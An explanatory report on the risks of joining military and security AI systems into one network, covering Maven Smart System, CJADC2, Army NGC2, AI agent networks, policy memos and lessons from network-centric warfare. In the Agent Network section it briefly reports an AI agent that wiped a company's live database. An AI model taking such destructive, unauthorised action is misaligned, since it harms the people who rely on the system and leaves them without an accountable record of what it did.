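# Risks of joining military and security AI into a single networked system

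## What joining military and security AI into one network means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in satellite images, follow aircraft on radar and recommend which weapon should strike which target. Intelligence services, border agencies and police forces use related software to watch people, vehicles and aircraft. Most of these tools began as separate systems, each with its own data, screens and operators. Governments are now linking them, so that data from one sensor can reach many commanders and, in some designs, trigger a weapon somewhere else. The Pentagon calls its version Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). A core component is Maven Smart System, Palantir software that US commands use to combine data, find targets and plan strikes. It had more than 100,000 users as of September, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More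 than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Command and control (C2) is the work of deciding what forces should do, ordering it and tracking the result. A battle network is the sensors, links, software, people and weapons through which a force finds targets and acts on them. *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts these parts into five elements: sensors, communications, processing, decision and "effects", which include jamming and cyberattack as well as bombs and missiles. Militaries had battle networks long before computers, using scouts, flags and telegraphs. They added AI largely because modern sensors produce far more data than people can look at.

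### From sensor to weapon to damage check

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the manual for choosing and attacking targets, lists six steps for handling a fast-moving target: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Suppose the target is a truck carrying a missile launcher, parked at the edge of a wood.

After a satellite or drone photographs the wood, a person or a machine has to notice the truck, and this was the first step to use AI. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that image-recognition models search live satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box on the user's screen around each possible target, which an analyst then confirms or rejects. At this stage the truck is only an "emerging target". It may move to the next stage, wait for more evidence, or turn out to be an ambulance and go on the no-strike list.

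To fix the truck, operators point more sensors at it until they know what it is, exactly where it is and roughly how long it will stay. This mostly involves combining data. A radar, a drone camera and a radio intercept may each have produced a track, a record of one object's positions over time, and software must work out whether the three tracks describe the same truck. North American air defence faces the same problem. Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021) describes Pathfinder, a machine-learning system that merges military, commercial and government sensor data into one picture, including data that staff previously left unexamined. Once the truck is fixed, sensors have to keep tracking it. If they lose it behind a hill, operators must fix it again, and perhaps find it again first.

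The decision comes in the step that the manual calls "target". Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians, match a weapon to the job and ask for approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this step can take a long time, which makes it an obvious one to speed up. A Maven algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or launchers that could make the strike, and users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

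Software now also does some of the weightier work of ranking targets. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that Maven, which includes the language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A language model can also answer an analyst's questions in plain English, or look for patterns across thousands of detections from the image models.

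Before a crew can engage the target, it must receive and understand the commander's order. Identification continues until the weapon is fired, in case something has changed. Sensors then scan the wood again to give a first estimate of the damage. That estimate is normally too uncertain to justify a second strike, though a confirmed miss may be enough. It also goes into the record that staff use to plan the next day's targets. If the truck was carrying irrigation pipe but the estimate is entered as "launcher destroyed", the network now contains a false report that looks confirmed.

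AI agents are involved in all six steps. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, memory and other agents. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes the same project as decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the path from sensor to weapon. The department states that the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously. They still have a good deal of influence, because a commander who chooses among four options depends on the process that produced them.

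A single aircraft with a good camera and a missile can carry out all six steps by itself. In a joined network, the steps are divided among many machines and several organisations, which can be linked very closely or only loosely.

### Interoperability, integration and four degrees of joining

Armed forces loosely use the two main terms for joining systems, "integration" and "interoperability". In *Integration is the New Black*, Nisser (2022) compared academic writing with doctrine and officers' debates in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and found that the meanings of both terms changed from text to text, sometimes within one country. He proposes a rough distinction between interoperability, the ability to work together, and integration, the merging of forces and capabilities. NATO defines interoperability broadly, to include shared doctrine and bases as well as equipment.

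For software, narrower definitions are more useful. Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange information and use it. Systems can exchange information and still fail to use it correctly. *Realizing the Potential of C4I* (1999), a National Research Council study of US military command systems, gives the example of a sensor that sends a target's coordinates to a missile launcher. If the two use different mathematical models of the Earth's shape, the message arrives intact but the launcher interprets the coordinates as the wrong location. Integration goes further by joining systems so that they depend on the same data, software, models or automated decisions.

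Four degrees of joining cover most of the ground between separate systems and fully merged ones.

- **Exchanging messages.** Each system does its own work and tells others the result. A Navy radar reports an aircraft to an Army missile battery, and the battery's crew decides what the report is worth.
- **Sharing data.** Systems pool what their sensors collect, and everyone works from the result. The National Research Council's example combines data from Patriot missile batteries, AEGIS warships and radar aircraft into one common operating picture, which then serves to coordinate them all.
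- **Sharing software or a model.** Units run the same program, or copies of it. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands use Maven, and that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.
- **Letting one system's output trigger another's action.** Nobody needs to read the message, because the receiving machine acts on it.

Two military commands can use the same model without a live connection or an exchange of radar data. According to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*, US Central Command used algorithms from the North American air-defence project to identify drones in the Middle East. A weakness in shared algorithms could affect both commands, even if a diagram of their network connections showed them as separate.

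Automatic triggering ranges from trivial to lethal. CSIS expects AI to redirect sensors and reallocate bandwidth without human approval, which few people would object to. At the other end, ships' close-in guns must fire at an incoming missile faster than a person can decide. Those guns are purpose-built and protect only one ship. The important step for a joined network is letting a detection in one organisation's system start an action in another's. CSIS suggests that better connections may themselves encourage this, because more data raises confidence in machine decisions and so strengthens the argument for automating more of them.

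### Loose and tight coupling

Coupling is how quickly and directly a change in one part of a system forces a change in another. *Accidents, Normal*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, uses a dam as an example of tight coupling and a university as an example of loose coupling. A dam has almost no slack, in the form of time, substitutes or other ways of doing the job, so when one component fails, nobody can isolate the failure and other components fail too. A university has more slack, so another teacher can take an absent colleague's class, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can retract a mistaken decision.

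Engineers can build slack into a system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control to deliberate decoupling. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

Coupling tends to rise with the degree of joining, but it is a separate property. Air-defence crews who share one picture of the airspace are loosely coupled if each checks it against its own radar before acting. They become tightly coupled once they have no time to check, even if the software has not changed. Tight coupling also makes a system respond quickly, which a crew needs when a missile is one minute away.

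### What "security" adds to "military"

Security AI includes the systems of organisations that do not fight wars, such as intelligence services, border agencies, homeland-defence bodies and police. These systems already overlap with military ones. VanHerck, a former commander of US Northern Command, writes that the command defends the American homeland and also supports federal, state and local agencies with military capabilities when they need them. Pathfinder uses civilian and government data to watch for threats over North America, and its algorithms have also been used in the Middle East, so software has already moved from homeland defence to a theatre of war. In Nisser's reading, British doctrine has used "integration" mainly to mean cooperation across government departments, so the British term includes civilian organisations.

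A radar track of a drone means much the same thing to an air force and a border agency. Police and intelligence services, however, collect records about people for particular purposes and under particular legal rules. A name that justified a few questions at a border crossing may be interpreted differently in a system that ranks people for attention or attack. Joining the systems makes it easier to share the record than to preserve the doubts and restrictions attached to it.

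### A country with ten air-defence sites

An invented country with ten air-defence sites spread along its borders makes the degrees easier to compare. Each site has a radar, a missile launcher, a crew and a program that labels whatever the radar detects as an airliner, a friendly military aircraft, a hostile aircraft or a drone. The sites bought their equipment at different times from different suppliers, and at first they work alone. If a hill hides a low-flying drone from one site, a neighbouring site may detect it but have no quick way to warn the first.

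The country first lets the sites exchange messages. A crew that spots an object sends the other crews the object's position, height and probable identity, and they weigh the report against what they see themselves.

Next it pools the data from all ten radars, the civil aviation authority's flight records and the border police's cameras into one shared picture, a display of who and what is where. A site can now prepare to fire at an aircraft that its own radar has not detected.

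Then the country replaces the ten labelling programs with one AI model, which it trains centrally and installs everywhere. The new model is better than any of the old programs.

Finally, the network automates the response. When the model labels an object hostile, the network assigns it to the best-placed site, whose launcher fires unless the crew intervenes within a few seconds.

One of three questions that apply at every stage is how many sites fail together. Before they were joined, the sites had their own weaknesses, which mostly showed up at different times. Joined sites can fail together because something they share is faulty (a common-cause failure) or because one site's failure brings down the next (a cascade).

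Joining the systems also makes it harder to find the cause of a mistake afterwards. If a standalone air-defence site shoots at an airliner, investigators have one radar, one program and one crew to examine. In the automated network, the error may have begun in a police camera, in the model's training or in the rule that assigned the target. There may also be no single faulty part, because a combined system can behave in ways that none of its components does alone. Engineers call this emergent behaviour.

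Joining the systems may also weaken human control. The crew at the lone site decides whether to fire, while the crew in the automated network has only a few seconds to decide whether to interrupt the system's firing, using a display that comes from the same network.

### Why join systems at all

Keeping systems separate can also get people killed, because information is lost or delayed between them. During the invasion of Grenada in 1983, US Marines and Army Rangers had not coordinated their radio frequencies and could talk only through offshore relay stations. The National Research Council cites a case in which the Marines did not know that the Rangers were pinned down without enough armour. In the 1991 Gulf War, incompatible systems could not transmit the daily air operations order to the Navy's carriers, so it had to be carried there on paper. Where systems are not linked, staff read data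 aloud or retype it from printouts, which is slow and introduces errors.

In a 2015 homeland defence case, a man flew a gyrocopter, a very small rotor aircraft, to the US Capitol. The Watch's *USNORTHCOM commander* (2021) reports that VanHerck cited the flight to show that the available sensors had failed to identify the aircraft. He complained that information already existed but sat in closed systems, and he estimated that about 98 percent of it was not shared.

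Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, similarly says in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says targeting work once took "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to another by hand. These are round numbers from people who were building or promoting the replacement, so the exact percentages are too rough to rely on. The general pattern is hard to doubt, though, because the older cases from Grenada and the Gulf show it too and have nothing to do with Maven.

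It is less clear how much joining this justifies. The National Research Council called interoperability essential, but concluded that not every system on a battlefield needs to work with every other one. It also warned that the links that help a force share information can help an attacker move between its systems. Many of the losses in these examples come from missing messages and unshared data. The forces in Grenada needed radios that could reach each other, which requires far less integration than a launcher that fires on another site's detection.

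## The programs that are connecting the systems

CJADC2 began in 2019 and is meant to connect detection, analysis and firing across the military services, not just their radios. In an example from Stars and Stripes (2025), a Navy ship or an Air Force jet detects a target and sends the data for rapid analysis, and ground forces then fire at the target. Accounts of the intended scope differ. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes connecting "selected" US assets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* describes a "network of networks" linking all of the military's sensors, data, weapons and decision-makers.

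CJADC2 is a concept, and each service builds its own part of it. The Army has Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Navy has Project Overmatch, and the Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System. All three are meant to end what officials call "swivel chair" analysis, in which someone reads one system's screen and types the result into another.

GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that six years into CJADC2, the services were still working largely in isolation. The Pentagon had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress, and units knew little about what others had learned from their experiments. Overly strict classification also kept command data from people who needed it. Officials could not name anyone working on that problem, and CJADC2's leaders told the auditors it was outside their purview. GAO made three recommendations and still lists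 all of them as open.

Based on these findings, CJADC2 as a whole is somewhere between exchanging messages and sharing data, with some commands much further along than others. GAO reasonably treats the separate projects as a cause of delay and waste, but their separation also leaves fewer ways for a fault in one service's software to reach another's.

### Maven Smart System

Maven is the nearest thing CJADC2 has to a common system. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to combat units. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon took its place. CSIS distinguishes the Maven program, which includes the models that recognise targets in images, from the Maven Smart System platform. The platform shows people those detections alongside the military's other information about an area.

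US Central Command's installation of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The feeds include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents, often in formats designed for a single machine. Maven puts them on one map, along with the positions and limits of friendly forces. A user who has confirmed a target and picked a weapon can order the strike from the same screen, then watch the result through the sensor feeds. Palantir's documentation describes the map as a "live, synchronized view", so a wrong label on it can mislead many people at once.

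Maven later gained language models through a Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool, Maven Threads, lets users analyse documents they upload. Another, Agent Studio, provides assistants supplied with an organisation's own information, and a third lets people who cannot program build functions that run on a language model. Commands can therefore build quite different tools on the same software, which makes it harder to know what "Maven" does at a given headquarters.

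Most of this joining is of the third degree, in which systems share software and models as well as data. Two features go a little further. Neither fires a weapon, but in both, one program's output starts another program's action. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, detections from drone sensors flowed into Maven and on to an AI agent, which recommended next steps. Maven also has a disclosure tool that tracks the rules on what the United States may show its allies and automatically sends releasable material to partner networks.

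The demand for Maven probably comes from its potential to reduce the staff needed for targeting. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The comparison probably overstates the software's benefit because it sets an exercise against a war, but even a tenth of that reduction would appeal to a commander short of staff.

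Funding for Maven has grown faster than its user base. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* reports that the contract was signed in May 2024 for an initial $480 million over five years, and that a year later its ceiling was nearly $1.3 billion. Mission Command Applications, the budget line that pays for Maven and related software, was about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion, of which over $1.5 billion would widen access to Maven. It plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years.

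The jump results from a March 9, 2026, memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget, which makes it much harder to drop than an experiment. In the memo, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), Feinberg promised "stable funding" for development and integration. He also made the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) solely responsible for overseeing Maven, a role it had shared with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

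Maven reportedly had 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper reported that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, counted about 50,000 in January 2026 and linked the doubling in users by September to the war with Iran. These counts are a poor measure of how deeply the system is integrated, because a person who opens the map once a week counts the same as one who plans strikes on it.

Maven is well established in targeting and intelligence, but its use in logistics and budgeting is still mostly a plan. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told a conference that his department was working to bring supply chains, force readiness, budgets and simulation into Maven. He wants a "golden thread" of data from the sensor to the decision and the action that follows, according to Defense One. The war had shown that planners needed a 90-day view of their munitions. At the conference that Harper covered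 in September, Stanley said that the department was "not good at" connecting its supply chains and logistics back to procurement.

### The Army's common data layer

Older Army systems each handled one job, such as artillery, supply or airspace. NGC2 replaces them with shared data for every level from the individual soldier to the corps. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* lists NGC2's four layers as transport, data, integration and applications. The transport layer carries information over satellite, ground radio or private 5G links. The data layer organises that information so that any application can use it. Soldiers mostly see only the applications.

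For about ten months the Army ran two versions of the system side by side. Anduril, a defence technology company, built a data layer from scratch with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. A team led by Lockheed Martin started from an existing modernised network with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced in June 2026 that both divisions would use a common layer led by Anduril, with software from Palantir and a smaller firm, Raft. Lockheed Martin continues to equip the 25th with the rest of the system, and each division can still choose its own applications and hardware.

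More than 60 companies contribute to NGC2, but its applications all depend on the same data layer. A badly written application may affect only the units that installed it, while a defect in the data layer could affect every application in both divisions. The Army accepted this risk in exchange for speed and for data that units can share without converting it. In a May 2026 exercise, the 25th Division connected sensors, artillery and airspace management on one platform while working from Hawaii, the Philippines and the US mainland.

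After a further trial in the California desert in July, the Army declared NGC2 ready for wider use, but Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). An internal Army memo in 2025 had criticised the security of an early prototype. I Corps headquarters is next to receive the system. The Army planned to equip all 11 divisions within five years, but Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators in May that it should take two or three.

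NGC2 clearly already uses shared data and shared software. It also shares a supplier with Maven, since Palantir's Foundry software supports the Army's data layer and Palantir's platform runs Maven. The announcements do not show how much code the two systems share, and therefore how many defects they could have in common.

### Agent Network and GenAI.mil

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, unveiled Agent Network on June 25, 2026, according to MeriTalk. The CDAO runs it with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir provides the command-and-control base, and Lumbra supplies the software that coordinates the agents' work. Stanley described the aim as "an interoperable network of AI agents" in the department's announcement.

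That phrase suggests that the agents trigger one another automatically. One agent could notice unusual radio traffic and a second could then search satellite images of the same place, without a person approving the handover. The department promises that agents do not select or strike targets by themselves, but this promise does not cover the earlier handovers.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports two doubts about AI agents. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues from computational theory that some tasks must exceed what a language model can compute reliably, because the model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the unit of text it processes. This is true of a single fixed-length answer, but the objection is weaker against agents, which can work through many steps and hand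 calculations to ordinary programs. The second doubt, from Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, is harder to dismiss. Pashkov expects agents to be very useful but worries about an agent that acts confidently with no log and no person accountable for it, and points to a company whose agent wiped a live database.

GenAI.mil is a separate project with a much wider audience. The department launched it in December 2025 to offer commercial AI models to its 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It began with Google's Gemini and later added tools from OpenAI and xAI. By May 2026, staff had more than 100,000 agents on it, DIGITIMES Asia's *Pentagon deploys 100,000 AI agents, escalating algorithm warfare with China* reported.

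The Pentagon classes GenAI.mil as an office project and Agent Network as a warfighting one, and most of those 100,000 agents probably do nothing more dangerous than summarise documents. GenAI.mil's agents share models but don't do much together. But the distinction between the two projects depends on what people connect to their agents, and the department encourages people to build their own. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

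### The policy that sets the pace

In a strategy memo issued on January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network and GenAI.mil, which was already running (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the CDAO to arrange for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and made this speed a primary criterion for buying models. His stated reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

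Several less noticed orders in the memo do more to join systems than the 30-day rule does. The CDAO may direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official, and intelligence data is to be treated similarly. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. Another order works in the opposite direction, because program managers must insist on modular designs with documented interfaces so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help.

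Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. Older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, so users could learn most of what they needed to know from a test before deployment. A general-purpose model does many tasks, and its successor may do them differently. They argue that if nobody has identified how the model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and work around it.

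Hegseth's argument also has some merit, because newer models are usually more capable and a unit that keeps an old model keeps its known faults. But the argument is stronger for one analyst's assistant than for a model in a joined network, where an update can change what many commands see on the same day and other software may rely on how the old model behaved.

More suppliers could reduce that problem. On May 1, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its model, the department raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Commands no longer have to depend on a single company's model, but they have more models to test. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

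In June the president extended the push beyond the armed forces. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the whole "national security enterprise", which includes the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Its most important order for joining systems gave military, intelligence and energy officials 120 days, until early October, to start joint exchanges of AI data and models that users can reach from several separately secured networks. An agency could then use models trained by another agency for its own missions.

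The 30-day deadline for deploying new models comes from Hegseth's January memo. Kane and Chaudhry write that NSPM-11 also requires agencies to deploy them within a month, but its published text contains no such rule. They have better support for their claim that the president put no single office in charge of assurance and directed no money to it. NSPM-11 divides the work on testing methods and baseline security among the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency, again with a 120-day limit. Officials therefore had to begin the exchanges and deliver the testing methods at about the same time, although having the methods first would be safer.

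### NATO, Britain and China

NATO bought its own version of Maven on March 25, 2025, for the command that runs the alliance's operations. NCIA, the agency that handles the alliance's technology purchases, reports in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that the process took only six months after NATO stated its requirement. In August, the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) described the software as deployed across the operations command.

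NATO was still rolling out Maven in March 2026. That month Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's joint force command in Norfolk, Virginia, said that the system was running at the alliance's supreme headquarters in Belgium and at Brunssum in the Netherlands, and that Norfolk would start integrating it in April or May. "We are at the foothills" of understanding what it can do, Morley told Rozouvan, in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*. Some NATO headquarters now share software, and the alliance has chosen the same supplier as the United States, Palantir. This should make it easier to exchange data with US commands, but it also makes the alliance and the United States dependent on the same company.

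Britain has chosen to connect many systems rather than buy a single one. Its Digital Targeting Web is a label for linking the targeting systems of all the services. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, found that it had no defined end state or measures of success. Most of the technology already existed, but in silos. The command responsible for results could coordinate the services but had little power to compel them, and the Ministry of Defence did not have a full picture of its own digital systems. GAO has made very similar complaints about CJADC2.

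The Army's contribution, ASGARD, is further along. Contractors delivered a prototype for an exercise in Estonia four months after the ministry awarded the contracts. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, General Sir Roly Walker, then head of the Army, said work that had taken hours now took minutes. The ministry gave no accuracy figures with that claim. A first version of the wider web has been tested with the Commando Force in Norway. Rozouvan reports in *UK DIP 2026* that officers expect an "incremental uplift" by the end of this year.

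The schedule for the full web has slipped, or at least the meaning of "full" has changed. RUSI recorded a commitment to full operational capability by the end of 2027, but the UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan*, published in June 2026, lists full operating capability among the investments for 2030 to 2035. The plan allots £1.8 billion to the web up to 2030 and £5.5 billion to the networks and cloud services that support it, then at least £17 billion to both over the following five years.

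China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) increasingly sees war as a confrontation between networks, or "opposing operational systems", according to the Pentagon's 2024 report on China, quoted in The Washington Times (2024). PLA writers call the way to win such a war "systems destruction warfare". Since 2021, the PLA has also promoted "multi-domain precision warfare", which combines AI, large data sets and space technology. SpaceNews likens this concept to the Pentagon's own strategies and notes that China had more than 1,000 satellites in 2024, over 360 of them for surveillance and reconnaissance.

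Pentagon analysts quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* judge that China is still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need for the kind of war its doctrine describes. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) lists a "true joint force" among the things the PLA is still trying to build. These judgements come from a rival government, so they deserve some caution, and they are not enough to say confidently which of the four degrees China has reached. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has been studying the American programs and concludes that the United States used to run separate AI projects and is now beginning to connect advanced models, cloud services and operational data on classified networks.

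### What governments have not disclosed

The American programs are unusually well documented for military software, but mostly through budgets, contracts and announcements. When DefenseScoop asked how far CJADC2 integration had come across the commands, and whether all of them could use the latest technology through Maven, a Pentagon official did not directly answer. The department also declined to explain its "Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters" initiative, the stated reason for the $1.5 billion Maven request. The department had set a July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that it had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

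Governments formally keep some of this information secret. Hegseth's memo has a classified annex, NSPM-11 calls for another, and the British government left some highly sensitive capabilities out of its investment plan. This secrecy is reasonable because an opponent who plans to destroy systems could use a list of connections to choose targets.

The announcements omit the details needed to determine how tightly these networks are coupled: which commands run the same version of a model, which detections pass from one organisation to another without review, and how long a headquarters could keep working if Maven stopped. They also do not describe a link in which one organisation's detection fires another's weapon.

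## Network-centric warfare: its claims and its record

The Pentagon's earlier attempt to build a joined force, called network-centric warfare, shaped American military spending from the late 1990s until about 2009. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Staff, introduced the idea to a wide naval readership in *Network Centric Warfare* (1998). A year later, Alberts, Garstka and Stein expanded the argument into a book, also titled *Network Centric Warfare*. Both works treat the connections between ships, aircraft and soldiers as a source of combat power in addition to what each can do alone.

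The theory is a chain of four claims, which Alberts and Garstka set out most compactly in 2001:

1. Connecting a force well improves the sharing of information.
2. Sharing improves the information itself and gives units a shared picture of the situation.
3. A shared picture lets units coordinate themselves, and it makes command faster.
4. All of this greatly improves results.

Advocates use the term "self-synchronisation" for units coordinating themselves. According to *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, scattered forces with better information than the enemy can organise themselves to carry out urgent tasks. For instance, a company commander who sees on the map that a neighbouring unit is in trouble could send help without waiting for an order from the brigade.

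Each of the four claims depends on the one before it. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 percent chance of holding in a given battle if the previous one has held. All four then hold in about 41 percent of battles, so the theory can disappoint even if each part is plausible. The early writings also left open the large practical question of whether everyone would belong to a single network or separate networks would link up as needed.

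### Building the network and keeping it connected

A working link increases information sharing. *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, compares two ways for fighter pilots to learn where other aircraft are. With voice radio alone, a controller in an AWACS radar aircraft reads out positions. Only one person can speak on a channel at a time, so the pilots hear at most three position updates every ten seconds, and they have to turn the words into a mental map while listening for the next report.

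Link 16, a jam-resistant data link, divides each second into 128 time slots. Each slot can carry one aircraft's position to everyone on the network, allowing up to 1,280 reports in ten seconds instead of three. Real networks use some slots for other messages, so the true advantage is smaller but still large. A harder problem was that manufacturers interpreted the Link 16 standard differently, so some aircraft that nominally shared the link had trouble exchanging messages.

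The Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS), which entered full development in 2003, was the most ambitious attempt to build a force around the theory. The Army wanted whole brigades of new vehicles, drones, robots and sensors on a common network, light enough to reach a distant war within 96 hours. Each manned vehicle had to fit inside a C-130 transport aircraft, which limited it to about 19 tons, less than a third of the weight of an Abrams tank. A vehicle that light cannot carry a tank's armour, but the Army argued that crews would need less armour because they would see the enemy and act first.

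Planners had little technical basis for expecting that much information. They had run wargames to expose problems with the concept, but the Army came to treat the games as proof that the concept worked. In 2001 the Army also halved the time for working out the concepts and requirements. Its branches wrote detailed requirements for their own equipment, but nobody described in similar detail how the whole brigade would fight. Engineers often could not tell how one requirement affected another.

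During development, the Army repeatedly scaled back the software that was meant to combine sensor reports. The network also lacked the bandwidth to carry data at the planned rate, and the time between detecting a target and firing at it grew longer. The vehicles' safety still depended on both the software and the network.

In Iraq and Afghanistan, crews then often failed to spot roadside bombs before they exploded, and no intelligence the Army could realistically get could replace physical protection. The Army eventually bypassed its own process for setting requirements and ordered V-shaped hulls, which deflect blasts. The Pentagon cancelled FCS in 2009. The Lexington Institute, a Washington-area think tank, puts the program's cost at nearly $20 billion and doubts that the lessons were worth it, though it credits FCS with useful work on secure communications and on engineering systems of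 systems.

Some of FCS's troubles had little to do with networking, including the weight limit, the schedule and a shortage of government engineers, so the program is weak evidence that nobody can build such a network. It is better evidence of the danger of relying on a network before it works, since the Army designed vehicles with less armour before it had the information that was supposed to make up for the loss.

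A few weeks before FCS entered full development, an armoured battalion in Iraq had to fight without that information. On April 2, 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion of the 3rd Infantry Division seized a bridge over the Euphrates southwest of Baghdad, which planners called Objective Peach. Marcone had received a warning that one Iraqi brigade was approaching, but about three attacked overnight, with thousands of soldiers and dozens of armoured vehicles. His battalion won, but he later told the magazine *Technology Review* that he had received essentially no information about the forces defending the bridge.

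Headquarters further back generally had a fuller picture than the units in front. RAND's *Army Network-Enabled Operations* (2012), whose cases from Iraq and Afghanistan include this battle, concluded that units below brigade level sometimes lacked a current or complete view of the enemy. Small units on the move or in remote outposts had the poorest access to the network, although they were the most likely to meet the enemy first.

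Objective Peach does not clearly support either the advocates of networks or their critics. Marcone's soldiers had a tracking system that showed them where friendly vehicles were, which is valuable in a night battle. But they knew little about the enemy, and they survived largely because they had heavy tanks, good night sights and support from artillery and aircraft. A battalion with the same tracking system but 19-ton vehicles would have been in much more danger.

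### Who appears in the shared picture

Friendly vehicles are easier to map than enemy forces because they report their own positions. Government Executive's *Contrasting rescue missions show effects of networked military communications* (2007) reports that in Iraq, the Army's Blue Force Tracker gave the exact location of friendly troops but not of the enemy. Units still relied mostly on human intelligence, such as informants, to find the enemy.

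Garstka accepted part of this criticism. In an interview with AFCEA, a military communications association, he said that the picture of enemy forces in 2003 was diffuse because it was on a different network from the picture of friendly forces, and that this caused commanders some of their major difficulties. Engineers can fix that fault by joining the two networks, but the joined network still won't show enemy forces that no sensor or informant has found.

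In RAND's assessment of the Army's networks, American forces had a tremendous advantage in conventional battles, where they could gather and share information faster than their opponents, but they often did not see or act first against irregular fighters. The Army had developed many of its sensors to find conventional armies, and these were poor at identifying fighters who looked like civilians until they attacked. Commanders also needed to know which local officials they could trust and what the insurgents wanted, and position reports did not contain that information.

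In naval air defence, radar can usually detect an aircraft, but identifying it is harder. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced air-defence system. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might.

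The error may have come from the track numbers that ships on a data link use to refer to each object they detect. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides labelled it 4131. Once the system identified the two tracks as the same aircraft, it kept 4131 and released 4474, which then went to a distant American military aircraft that was descending. Some later analysts think Rogers asked about 4474, the airliner's old number, and someone looked it up and read out the other aircraft's altitude.

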